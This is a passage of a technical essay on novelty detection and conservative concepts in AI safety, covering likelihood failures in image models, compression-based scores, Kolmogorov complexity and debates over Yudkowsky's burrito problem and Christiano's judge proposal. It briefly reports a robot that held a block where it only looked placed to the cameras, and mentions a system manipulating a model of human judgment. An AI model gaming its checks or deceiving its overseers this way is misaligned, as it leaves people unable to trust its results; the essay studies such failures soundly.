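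Neither kind of system measures whether a consequence is *new*, which is closer to what proposals for conservative planning need. Measuring this would require a record of past consequences and a way to describe them. *SafePred* predicts consequences as sentences, so scoring them by perplexity would make a familiar outcome look novel if the model described it in unusual words. Comparing the files before and after an action would not depend on wording, but someone would still have to decide whether deleting the archive counts as a change to one folder or to 40,000 files.

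## House numbers among photographs: description length as a neutral measure

A score based on probability can rank an endlessly repeated sentence as more normal than anything a person would write. Image models make a similar mistake. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. The models gave higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

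They reported likelihood in *bits per dimension*, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. The result is roughly the number of bits per value that a code built from the model would need, so lower means more likely. For Glow, a normalizing flow, the figures were:

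| Images | Bits per dimension under Glow trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| SVHN | 2.389 |
| One flat colour | 0.589 |

The gap between new CIFAR-10 images and house numbers is 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits per image, so the model assigns a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the likelihood of a typical photograph from CIFAR-10, the collection it was trained on. Two other kinds of model also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, and averaging five copies of Glow barely changed the result. A Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

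### Why house numbers look normal

One explanation is that simple images take few bits to encode. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, averaged the pixels of random noise images over larger and larger blocks, which made the images steadily simpler. The likelihood rose at each step. Across 12 sets of images, the correlation between compressed file size and likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 was −0.90 or stronger. File size alone detected house numbers about as badly as the model did, with an AUROC of 0.077 against 0.083.

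Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced this to the way a flow reaches a high likelihood, which is by predicting some pixels from others. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and a flow that learns this from photographs of horses can use it equally well on a house number, which has large patches of one colour. Nalisnick and colleagues give a related explanation. Pixels in the two sets have about the same average values, but they vary less in SVHN, so the house numbers lie nearer the middle of the distribution.

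Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame bad density estimates. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples, so its true density there should be zero, and a model that gives it a positive density is wrong. Although they don't mention it, this argument holds under any reversible change of coordinates. Such a change can raise or lower a positive density arbitrarily, which is why even a perfect density model is not enough to detect novelty, but it can't make a zero density positive.

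Finding where the density is zero is difficult because, as Kirichenko and colleagues prove, the training objective doesn't determine it. For any model with a bounded density, we can draw balls around the training images so small that together they hold at most half of the probability. If we keep the density inside the balls and move the rest of the probability to a few house numbers, the new model fits the training images exactly as well as the old one, just as the examined emeralds fit both "green" and "grue". The network's design and the training procedure determine which of these models we get.

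Their experiments support this. A flow trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN learned to separate them, so it had the capacity to tell them apart. When they replaced the pixels with features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, an ordinary flow trained on CIFAR-10 separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.73.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that low density is the wrong test, because normal images belong to the model's typical set, which need not include its points of highest density. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, for example, is densest at its centre, yet nearly every draw from it lies about 55 units away. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, start from the same mismatch between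 where density is highest and where samples fall. On this view, a model might be right to give house numbers a high density, because they could occupy a tiny region that samples almost never reach.

As with text, the remedy is to set a threshold on both sides, so that images with unusually short descriptions are flagged as well as those with unusually long ones. When Serrà and colleagues tried this with Glow, the AUROC for house numbers rose to 0.845, but for CelebA's photographs of celebrities it was 0.458, worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues also call it arbitrary to prefer the typical set to other, similar sets.

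For this pair of datasets, bad estimation seems the most convincing explanation, and the estimates err in the direction they do because simple images take few bits to encode. But Zhang and colleagues also prove that every test based on a single image does no better than guessing against some sources of novel images, because different collections of images can produce the same scores, as Jaziri and colleagues also showed. Someone therefore still has to specify which kinds of novelty matter.

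### Dividing by a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say so by training a second model. They treat an image as a mixture of background and meaningful content, and want a score that depends only on the content. The second model learns from corrupted copies of the known images, in which a random 10% to 20% or so of the values have been replaced. This damages the objects but preserves general properties, such as how much of the picture is black. The score is

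LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p is the model of the known images and p₀ the background model. If both predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels. Low values indicate novelty.

| Known items | Novel items | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| DNA from known bacteria | DNA from bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

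The DNA result matters because its novel items are the kind a laboratory would meet. The plain likelihood of a DNA fragment depended mostly on its proportion of G and C, which varies widely among bacteria, and the ratio removed most of that influence.

The background model corresponds to µ in the network example, so a classifier trained to tell known items from corrupted ones should in theory rank items much as the ratio does. But such a classifier scored 0.455 on the digits and 0.635 on the bacteria, well below the ratio's scores.

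The choice of background also decides which novelties the ratio can find. *Resultant*, an analysis of several such corrections, measures the gap between the average scores of known and novel items. *Resultant* (2024) shows that dividing by p₀ widens this gap by

E_novel[log p₀(x)] − E_known[log p₀(x)],

where E is an average. This is positive only if the background model finds the novel items more probable than the known ones. The correction therefore helps with novel images that are simpler than the known ones, like house numbers, and can hurt with more complicated ones. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, likewise found that methods relying on corrupted copies as artificial outliers fail on some novel sets.

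### A file compressor as the background

Serrà and colleagues need no second model. They compress the image with a lossless program such as PNG, divide the length of the file in bits by the number of values to get L(x), and compute

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

with both terms in bits per value. High scores indicate novelty. Suppose the compressor needs 4.5 bits per value for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 2.2 for a house number. With the averages for Glow, the photograph scores 3.46 − 4.5 = −1.04 and the house number 2.39 − 2.2 = 0.19, so the house number is now the more novel.

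Subtracting a file length is the same as dividing by a probability. If no file is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−file length) add up to at most 1 over all possible images, so they can serve as probabilities. The compressor is then a model p₀, S is the logarithm of p₀/p, and choosing a compressor means choosing a reference measure. If a format stored every value in 8 bits, L would be 8 for every image and S would rank images exactly as plain likelihood does, as with a uniform µ.

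With Glow and the compressor FLIF, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950. The results for three compressors show how much depends on the choice:

| Known images | Novel images | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (photographs of objects) | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
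| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |

Serrà and colleagues see no large differences between compressors apart from a few isolated cases, such as the digits, where JPEG2000 does no better than guessing and FLIF is almost perfect. No compressor is best in every comparison. All three are image compressors with built-in assumptions about how neighbouring pixels relate, so "general-purpose" is relative here. Using FLIF to correct PixelCNN++, a model that predicts pixels one after another, lowered the AUROC for TinyImageNet from 0.642 to 0.589.

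### How the corrections stand now

The effect persists in newer models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that input complexity strongly affects diffusion models too, and proposes a likelihood ratio to correct for it.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, conclude that the corrections fix only part of the problem. They object that a complexity estimate can be arbitrary and that some kinds of data have no suitable compressor. A background model adds computation and needs examples of something other than the known data. Instead, they run a flow backwards, which turns an image into noise. If the image is normal, its thousands of noise values should look like independent draws from a bell curve. They check this with two statistical tests, one for whether the values fit the curve's shape and one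 for whether they contain regular patterns. They report that the method consistently beat likelihood and two corrected scores.

The method needs no µ, but it depends on the coordinates of the noise. Rotating the noise space at random does not change the bell curve, so the rotated flow describes the same distribution of images, but the rotation would scramble the patterns that the tests look for. The method works because trained flows happen to leave visible traces of odd images along their own axes.

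Bomatter and colleagues also repeat a warning about image size. In an earlier study, a different detector separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the smaller photographs, which blurs them, and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. The detector had apparently learned to recognise blur.

The theoretical prospects for detection are slightly better than the impossibility proof suggests. According to *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), detection is often learnable if the amount of data required is allowed to vary with the kind of novelty, even when no fixed amount is enough for every kind.

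### The shortest possible description

A best possible compressor would be a neutral background for everything, and mathematicians defined one in the 1960s. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of an item x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen computer, the *reference machine*, print x and stop. The machine must be *universal*, meaning that it can imitate any other machine if given a suitable interpreter, and no program may be the beginning of another.

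The matching probability is the *universal prior*. It sums 2^(−length) over every program that prints x, so it is roughly the chance that the machine prints x when its program is chosen by coin tosses. Short programs dominate the sum, and the prior equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor.

For novelty, the useful quantity is the *randomness deficiency* of x relative to a distribution P,

−log₂ P(x) − K(x|P),

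where K(x|P) is the length of the shortest program for x on a machine that already has a description of P. The first term is the length of x in the code designed for P. The deficiency is therefore the number of bits that a cleverer description saves.

Every sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has probability 2^(−1000), so they all rank the same by likelihood, including 1,000 heads in a row. But if a 40-bit program can print 1,000 heads, that sequence has a deficiency of 1,000 − 40 = 960 bits. A typical sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so its deficiency is near zero.

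Large deficiencies are rare. If x has a deficiency of at least k, then P(x) is at most 2^(−k) × 2^(−K(x|P)). Over all x, the numbers 2^(−K(x|P)) add up to at most 1, so the items with a deficiency of at least k have a total probability of at most 2^(−k). For example, fewer than one coin sequence in 1,000 has a deficiency of 10 or more.

The compressor score approximates this quantity, using the trained model for P and the compressed file for the shortest program. The file and its decompressor together form a program that prints the image, so the file can be shorter than K by at most a constant, the size of the decompressor. The total score for an image, 3,072 × S, is therefore at most the true deficiency plus that constant.

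A high score is evidence that the model did not produce the image, whichever compressor the user chose beforehand, but a low score may only mean that the compressor missed a pattern in the image. For example, FLIF would compress a picture whose pixels follow the digits of π no better than noise, though a short program can print it.

Better software can narrow this gap by finding shorter descriptions of an image, but researchers can't in general prove that they have found the shortest, because no program can compute K. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

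### What the choice of machine changes

K depends on the reference machine, and the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

To see why, take the shortest program for x on U and put in front of it an interpreter that lets V run U's programs. The result prints x on V and is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

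A similar argument applies to re-descriptions of the items. If a program f converts one digital format into another, then K(f(x)) is at most K(x) plus the length of f and a constant. Converting photographs between lossless formats therefore changes a deficiency by at most roughly the length of the conversion programs. The bound also holds for the map from the collider section that swaps a normal item and an outlier, because a program for that map has to specify both items and is therefore long if they are complicated. This is a much stronger guarantee than density provides, and for long data it comes close to independence from representation.

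For a single verdict it may not. Suppose that "all emeralds are green" takes 10 bits to describe on machine A and "all emeralds are grue" takes 40, while on machine B the lengths are reversed. Give each hypothesis a prior of 2^(−description length), ignoring all other hypotheses. Someone then examines emeralds after the start of 2050 with a colour meter that is right 90% of the time. Each "green" reading multiplies the odds for green over grue by 0.9/0.1 = 9.

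| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of green to grue at the start | 1.07 billion to 1 | 1 to 1.07 billion |
| After a million green emeralds examined before 2050 | 1.07 billion to 1 | 1 to 1.07 billion |
| After 10 "green" readings from 2050 on | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |

Ten readings are enough to overcome a constant of 30 bits, and one would be enough with a perfect meter. But readings from before 2050 don't change the odds. When the first emerald of 2050 is green, a user of machine A will have expected it, but a user of machine B will have given it a one-in-a-billion chance.

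Defenders often reply with a theorem by Ray Solomonoff, who introduced the universal prior. If a computable process generates an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, the expected squared errors of predictions made with the universal prior add up to at most K × (ln 2)/2, where K is the complexity of the process in bits. The limit is 3.5 when K is 10 and 13.9 when K is 40, so a bad machine causes a limited amount of error. But the theorem does not limit when the errors happen, and the user of machine B makes a large one when a new kind of case first appears, which is when people want a novelty detector.

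Kolmogorov expected description lengths on reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be practically unique. That seems right for a novel, and a few hundred bits also seem too few to matter when a house number and a photograph differ by 3,300. They could reverse closer comparisons between images, though, and the judgment about a single emerald depends on only 30 bits, so the choice of machine could reverse that too.

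### The search for a natural machine

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter examined how a badly chosen reference machine affects AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI uses a universal prior over possible environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter constructed a prior that gives great weight to environments in which any departure from some fixed policy leads to zero reward forever. The agent then follows that policy, however poor, as long as it expects even a little reward from it, so it never discovers that departing from the policy would not have had this result.

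This is worse than the emerald case because an agent's beliefs determine what data it gets, whereas a predictor sees the next emerald whatever it believes and eventually corrects its mistakes from the data. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of universal machine. A system that avoids every action its detector scores as novel could have the same problem, since it would never collect the observations that might change the score.

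In *Stationary algorithmic probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to rule out perverse machines as unnatural, on the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. In his process, a machine runs a random program. If the program makes it behave like another machine, the process continues from that machine, and so on. If the process settled down, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is, without anyone having to choose a starting point.

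Müller proved that the process never settles into such a distribution over the set of all universal machines, because some machines differ only in how they label their outputs and the process favours no labelling over another. Goodman found the same symmetry between green and grue. Müller argued that any other attempt to remove the constants should fail for the same reason. Restricting the set of machines can help in some cases, but someone must then choose the restriction.

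Hutter's own defence in earlier work was the "short compiler assumption", that any two machines people find natural can imitate each other with short programs. This is plausible for the programming languages people use, and it explains why they rarely notice the problem. But a grue speaker could make the same assumption about the machines her community finds natural. As an answer to Goodman, the assumption relies on people's shared sense of what is natural, much as entrenchment does.

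In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg questions whether a preference for simplicity explains the theory's good predictions. He restates the theory as ordinary Bayesian inference over all effectively computable hypotheses. A universal prior gives every such hypothesis some weight, and good long-run predictions follow from that. The theory therefore assumes that the world's patterns are computable, and does not justify preferring short descriptions. A defender can accept this and still value the theory, because assuming only computability is much weaker than choosing a list of features. But a single novelty judgment depends on the particular weights, which the computability assumption does not determine.

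Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023) that the two standard replies to critics conflict. Defenders respond to the objection that the prior depends on the machine by saying that different universal priors converge as data accumulate. They respond to the objection that nobody can compute the prior by saying that computable approximations exist. But Neth shows that these approximations do not always converge with one another, so two people using different respectable approximations could keep disagreeing however much evidence they share.

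They can avoid this if each gives some weight to the other's approximation, because a Bayesian who gives a hypothesis some weight from the start will, if it is true, come to predict as well as it does. That requires them to agree in advance on which hypotheses to give weight. A laboratory does something similar when it settles on FLIF, or on the shortest file that any of several compressors produces, an option Serrà and colleagues also tried. Using the shortest file makes the verdict depend less on the weaknesses of one program, but the laboratory still has to choose the programs.

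## The burrito: what a conservative concept needs before it means anything

People who start from different reference machines tend to agree once they have plenty of data. In a problem that AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky poses on Arbital, an advanced AI system sees only ten examples, five burritos and five non-burritos, before someone asks it for a sixth burrito.

The simplest concept that separates burritos from non-burritos could be very broad. None of the non-burritos was a poisoned burrito, so the simplest rule doesn't need to mention poison. A designer could add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin to the non-burritos, but the system might then avoid that toxin and still allow ricin. After an example with ricin, it might still allow radioactive iodine.

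Yudkowsky therefore proposes asking for a conservative concept, which is narrow as well as simple but still allows a sixth burrito that isn't a molecular copy of one of the first five. The five examples happen to contain no poison, so he hopes that a concept drawn tightly around them would exclude it even though nobody thought to forbid it.

Yudkowsky also wants the concept to cover objects, not images of them, because a poisoned burrito and a safe one can look the same to a camera. A comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a robot that researchers taught to recognise when a block was in a slot, and then to put it there. The robot instead held the block where it only looked to the cameras as if it was in the slot. Adding the robot's joint positions to its data apparently fixed the problem.

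*Conservative planning* applies the same idea to methods. A conservative system would make a burrito the way people usually do, by buying ingredients and cooking them, rather than by building nanomachines to assemble one. If an unusual step had large advantages, the system could ask the user before taking it. Yudkowsky warns that a powerful system might still find a dangerous object inside a narrow concept, so the definition of "conservative" would have to be free of loopholes.

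### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether this needs a special method. Christiano (2016) suggested that the system keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the object most likely to be a burrito. That object may not be the most burrito-like one.

Suppose the system has a list of concepts and considers every one that fits the ten examples. The five known burritos belong to all of these concepts, so each has probability 1 of being a burrito. A new object can also have probability 1 only if it belongs to all of them. The system would therefore choose from the region where these concepts overlap, which is no broader than any one of them.

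Yudkowsky replied with an example in which the good burritos are fresh and the rejected ones stale. The system might then make a burrito fresher than any it has seen, or otherwise go further in whatever direction separates the two groups. This could happen if every concept on the list has the form "less than so many hours old". Adding "about as old as the good examples" would keep the system within the familiar range. Yudkowsky accepted that enough hypotheses might make the two proposals equivalent, but did not think this was obvious. He also worried that an object's appearance could manipulate the system's model of human judgment into certainty.

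A related method asks the user whenever the listed concepts disagree. If the list has N concepts and one of them is right, each answer eliminates at least one, so the system asks at most N − 1 questions. But it will ask about a toxin only if some concept on the list takes toxins into account.

Three days later, Christiano separated two ways of defining the goal. In one, the system has to extend "burrito" to new cases as people intend, which he felt hopeless about. In the other, a burrito is whatever a judge with enough time would accept. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a system that earns reward from the judge will learn it, so nobody has to design conservatism separately.

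Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that nobody could tamper with and that recognised poisons its builders didn't know about. Christiano thought the judge probably needed to be only modestly more powerful than the system making burritos. If the judge checks 1% of the burritos, it can spend 50 times as many resources on each check as the system spends making a burrito, and total resource use rises by only half. The judge could also examine each step of a plan before the system carried it out. Christiano said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win. The judge also needs a representation of each burrito, and if that representation includes no chemical test, the judge would accept a poisoned one.

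### What survives a change of description

If every object in concept A is also in concept B, this remains true under any invertible re-description, which only gives the objects new coordinates. The share of the data that a concept covers also stays the same, because each object keeps its probability.

The first fact makes "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" narrower than "all odd numbers" in every description. But it doesn't rank "odd numbers between 3 and 19" against "primes from 3 upward", because 15 belongs only to the first and 23 only to the second. The second fact doesn't rank them either, because both concepts cover all four known members.

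Ranking such pairs requires a measure. Suppose burritos weigh between 100 g and 1 kg and come with seven possible fillings, and all the known burritos contain beans and weigh 200 to 300 g. One concept allows any filling at 200 to 300 g, and another allows beans at any weight.

| Concept | Share of possible burritos, weight in grams | Share, logarithm of weight |
|---|---|---|
| Any filling, 200 to 300 g | 11% | 18% |
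| Beans, any weight | 14% | 14% |

The first concept covers fewer possible burritos if equal intervals in grams count equally, and the second covers fewer if equal ratios do.

"Simple" likewise needs a language in which to describe concepts, and "similar", which matters for conservative plans, needs a metric. Finding "the simplest narrow concept" also requires a rule for trading simplicity against narrowness. Without one, the system can't decide whether adding "beans" to its definition narrows the concept enough to justify the added complexity.

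### Testing the concept on poison

Suppose the known burritos contain about 2 g of salt each, with a standard deviation of 0.5 g. One new burrito has 2.6 g of salt. Another has a normal amount of salt and 0.1 mg of a toxin. A third has 0.1 mg of a harmless flavouring from a chilli that none of the known burritos contained. Suppose a dangerous dose is 60 g of salt or 0.1 mg of the toxin. The table gives each new burrito's distance from the average known one.

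| What the system records | Saltier | Poisoned | New chilli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grams of each substance | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Each substance, divided by its spread | 1.2 | infinite | infinite |
| Share of a dangerous dose | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

If the system records only appearance, no concept can exclude the poisoned burrito without excluding the safe ones. If it records grams, the poisoned burrito looks more normal than the saltier one. Dividing by the spread excludes both the poison and the new chilli, because any amount of a substance absent from all the examples is infinitely far from normal. Only the last row separates the poison from the chilli, and it requires someone to know which substances are dangerous.

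More examples would help. If one burrito in 50 contains the new chilli, a sample of five will lack it about 90% of the time, and a sample of 200 about 2% of the time. A system that had seen 200 varied burritos would probably allow the chilli and still exclude the toxin, even if no one had told it which poisons to avoid. This is the benefit Yudkowsky hoped for, but it depends on recording the burritos' chemistry and giving trace amounts enough weight.

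### Designers, labels and harms

The designer could choose the features, as engineers do when they specify the conditions a car must handle. Recording every substance in a burrito is much less work than listing every poison. But the designer still has to think of including chemistry, and the next danger might be a property that no chemical test measures, such as the temperature of the filling.

The choice could instead be learned from labelled examples, and a commenter on Arbital argues for reducing nearly all such problems to learning. People would reject plans with large side effects, and the system would learn to avoid them. The commenter cites the poor record of hand-coded rules compared with learning. But the same labels can fit several concepts. In a standard example on the same page, every photograph with a hidden tank was taken on a sunny day, so the labels fit "tanks", "sunny days"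 and "bright pixels" equally well. The person replying to the comment also worries that a test using the same kinds of problem as the training would not reveal the mistake before it mattered.

The penalty for each kind of error could also decide which objects count as burritos. In a comment on Arbital, someone suggests a simple classifier that treats a false acceptance as 100 times worse than a false rejection. With that weighting, the system should accept an object only if its probability of being a burrito is above 100/101, or about 99%. This moves the threshold but does not change which objects look more probable. The rate of false acceptances also depends on which non-burritos the designer samples, just as it depends on µ, the prior on anomalies, in network monitoring. Earlier in the same discussion, someone had asked whether the idea could fairly be described as a simple classifier that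 avoids false positives. Yudkowsky answered that every classifier is meant to avoid them, so a useful description has to explain how.

### The learner's own concepts

On Arbital, Yudkowsky also suggests defining conservatism relative to the system's current world-model and conceptual language. To catch loopholes, the definition would count an object as exceptional if it were the only one in the narrow concept with some special property that the system was looking for. He notes that, oddly, every planned event might then be special because the system planned it. The definition also depends on vocabulary, because if the language can express every predicate, every burrito is the only one with some property.

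The mathematician Stuart Armstrong explains a related approach in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Suppose a system learns to recognise happy people from pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it. Once it finds pictures in which the face and the word don't match, it should produce two candidate meanings instead of silently keeping one. Armstrong says that counting exactly two features is a human judgment, because an image of two identical digits, one above the other, contains hundreds of features, such as the upper-left curve of a zero.

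Unlabelled data can show which of these features matter. The top and bottom digits become the useful features if the system is given many images of a zero above a one, and the left and right halves become useful if it is given digits whose halves don't match. For burritos, the system would need examples of food that looks the same but affects people differently.

This lets the learner discover ambiguities that its designers missed, but only after its data or its model includes a case where the features don't occur together. Some concepts also have several reasonable extensions. Armstrong's example is temperature, which led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel. He considers whether human values can be extended well to be more an experimental question than a theoretical one.

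### Does the world supply a representation?

If all capable learners ended up with the same concepts, a designer could use those without having to choose. John Wentworth proposed something like this in 2021 as the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It holds that a short summary of a physical system captures nearly everything about it that matters far away, and that people and many kinds of AI system learn roughly the same summaries. Quine and Lewis also looked for kinds or properties in nature, but Wentworth makes claims about what learners will do.

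A theorem that Wentworth and David Lorell published in 2025 supports part of this. It concerns two learners who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X and Y. The first learner uses a variable A that can be read from either part alone. The second uses a variable B that accounts for everything the parts have in common, so X and Y are independent given B. But X and Y always give the same value of A, and independent readings can always agree only if one value is possible. B therefore determines A.

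If two burritos come from the same pot, either one reveals how spicy the pot was. Any learner whose model explains what the burritos have in common must be able to work out the spiciness. But if only one spoonful of filling contains a toxin, the theorem gives no reason to expect a shared concept. The theorem also assumes that the learners already make the same predictions, which isn't true of two people when one expects green emeralds and the other expects grue ones.

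Experiments on neural networks address the same question. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. As vision and language models grow, the distances between items in their representations become more alike. In one test, the researchers took 1,024 captioned pictures and compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model.

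Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated this comparison with 15 million items to choose neighbours from, and the overlap fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. For a picture of a car, the vision model might find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Agreement stayed stable when the neighbourhood was always 1% of the collection. They conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine structure. That is discouraging for the burrito example, because telling a safe burrito from a poisoned one requires a fine distinction within a category.

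Large models can also look alike by chance, because they have more dimensions and more layers to compare. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects for this by randomly re-pairing the items to see what score unrelated models would get. The correction lowered the correlation between language models' ability and a measure based on all pairwise similarities from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also favours shared relations over shared distances.

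However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, find that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers. With fixed layers, the trend in overall similarity kept its sign, so they regard convergence of distances as an open question. They also attribute at least part of the drop in neighbour overlap to scale, because the ten nearest items are closer together in a larger collection.

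Shi and colleagues arrange the kinds of agreement by strength, which makes it possible to ask what a novelty detector needs:

1. Two models give each item the same nearest neighbours.
2. Starting from any item, they put all the others in the same order of distance.
3. They put all the distances between pairs in the same order.
4. They give the same distances.

Ranking new items by their distance to the nearest known one requires the third kind of agreement. Suppose two models both place new object A nearest to one burrito and new object B nearest to another. The distances are 1 and 2 in the first model, and 2 and 1 in the second. The models agree on the nearest neighbours but disagree about which object is more novel. Agreement on neighbours, the best-supported kind, is therefore not enough for this ranking.

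Networks might also converge because they share architecture and training data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that language models with random weights are more alike than trained ones, and attributes the similarity that remains after training to these shared factors. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports support for convergence in networks that predict how a scene will change, but also finds that their architecture limits it.

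*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and suggests examining how models use representations in tasks. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that models share semantic structure but argues that a statistical model of reality isn't the kind of thing representations could converge to. Agreement due to shared training would still help a designer by making verdicts more consistent. But this agreement would work like Goodman's entrenchment, and might fail on the first object unlike anything in the training data.

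### Caution relative to a prior

Some formal proposals specify what their caution is relative to. In *inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the system treats the designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted in the training situations. It stays uncertain about the value of features absent from those situations, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward across the plausible reward functions. In their example, the designer never considered lava, so the robot is uncertain how lava affects the reward and avoids it.

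Suppose a kitchen robot's prior allows any untested ingredient to be worth anything from −10 to 10. The worst case for an unfamiliar powder is −10, so the robot leaves it out. But if the robot's features classify the powder as salt, the robot assigns it the known value of salt and uses it. The robot is therefore cautious only about unfamiliarity that its features can represent.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a broader version in 2020. Their agent considers many models of the world, keeps the most probable ones until their total probability reaches a chosen level, and chooses actions with the best worst-case result under those models. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person. They proved that, under an assumption about the set of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event of a kind that hasn't happened before. Its performance comes to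 match or exceed the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often.

The idea behind the proof resembles grue. Any ordinary model of the world has a twin that makes the same predictions until someone first uses a nanomachine, then predicts no reward ever again. No past observation counts against the twin. If describing the extra event takes 10 bits, the twin has about a thousandth of the ordinary model's probability. If the agent had only these two models, it would have to keep more than 99.9% of the total probability to take the twin into account. With a 40-bit description, it would have to keep all but about a trillionth. The description language therefore affects which unprecedented events the agent avoids at a given level of pessimism. So does the mentor's behaviour, because anything the mentor does becomes a precedent.

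### Requiring normality under many descriptions

A designer who can't choose one description could use several and accept only objects that are normal under all of them. The resulting concept lies inside each of the separate ones, so it is at least as narrow as each of them in any coordinates. The cost is more false alarms. If 20 independent detectors each flag 5% of normal items, the share of normal items that at least one of them flags is

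1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the detectors always agree, the share stays at 5%, and real detectors fall in between. Gröger and colleagues describe the same effect when researchers search many pairs of layers for the best match.

Lowering each detector's false alarm rate to 0.25% brings the total back to about 5% but makes each detector less sensitive. In the patient example, a detector that watched only the shifted feature caught 85% of anomalies at a 5% false alarm rate. At 0.25%, it would catch 49%.

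The designer could instead use known normal items to set one threshold for the combined score, which would also account for overlap between the detectors, but five burritos are too few for this. An ordinary sixth burrito has a one-in-six chance of looking more novel than all five examples, because each of the six is equally likely to be the most unusual. To wrongly reject at most 5% of ordinary burritos, the designer would need at least 19 examples. With 20 independent scores, rejecting any burrito that was more unusual than all five examples on at least one score would exclude 97% of ordinary burritos.

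Adding every possible predicate makes the test useless. With n possible objects, 2ⁿ⁻⁵ predicates are true of all five known burritos, by the same counting argument as in the ugly duckling theorem. Any new object satisfies exactly half of them, so an ordinary sixth burrito fails as many as a brick does. One of these predicates is "identical to one of these five burritos", so only exact copies satisfy them all.
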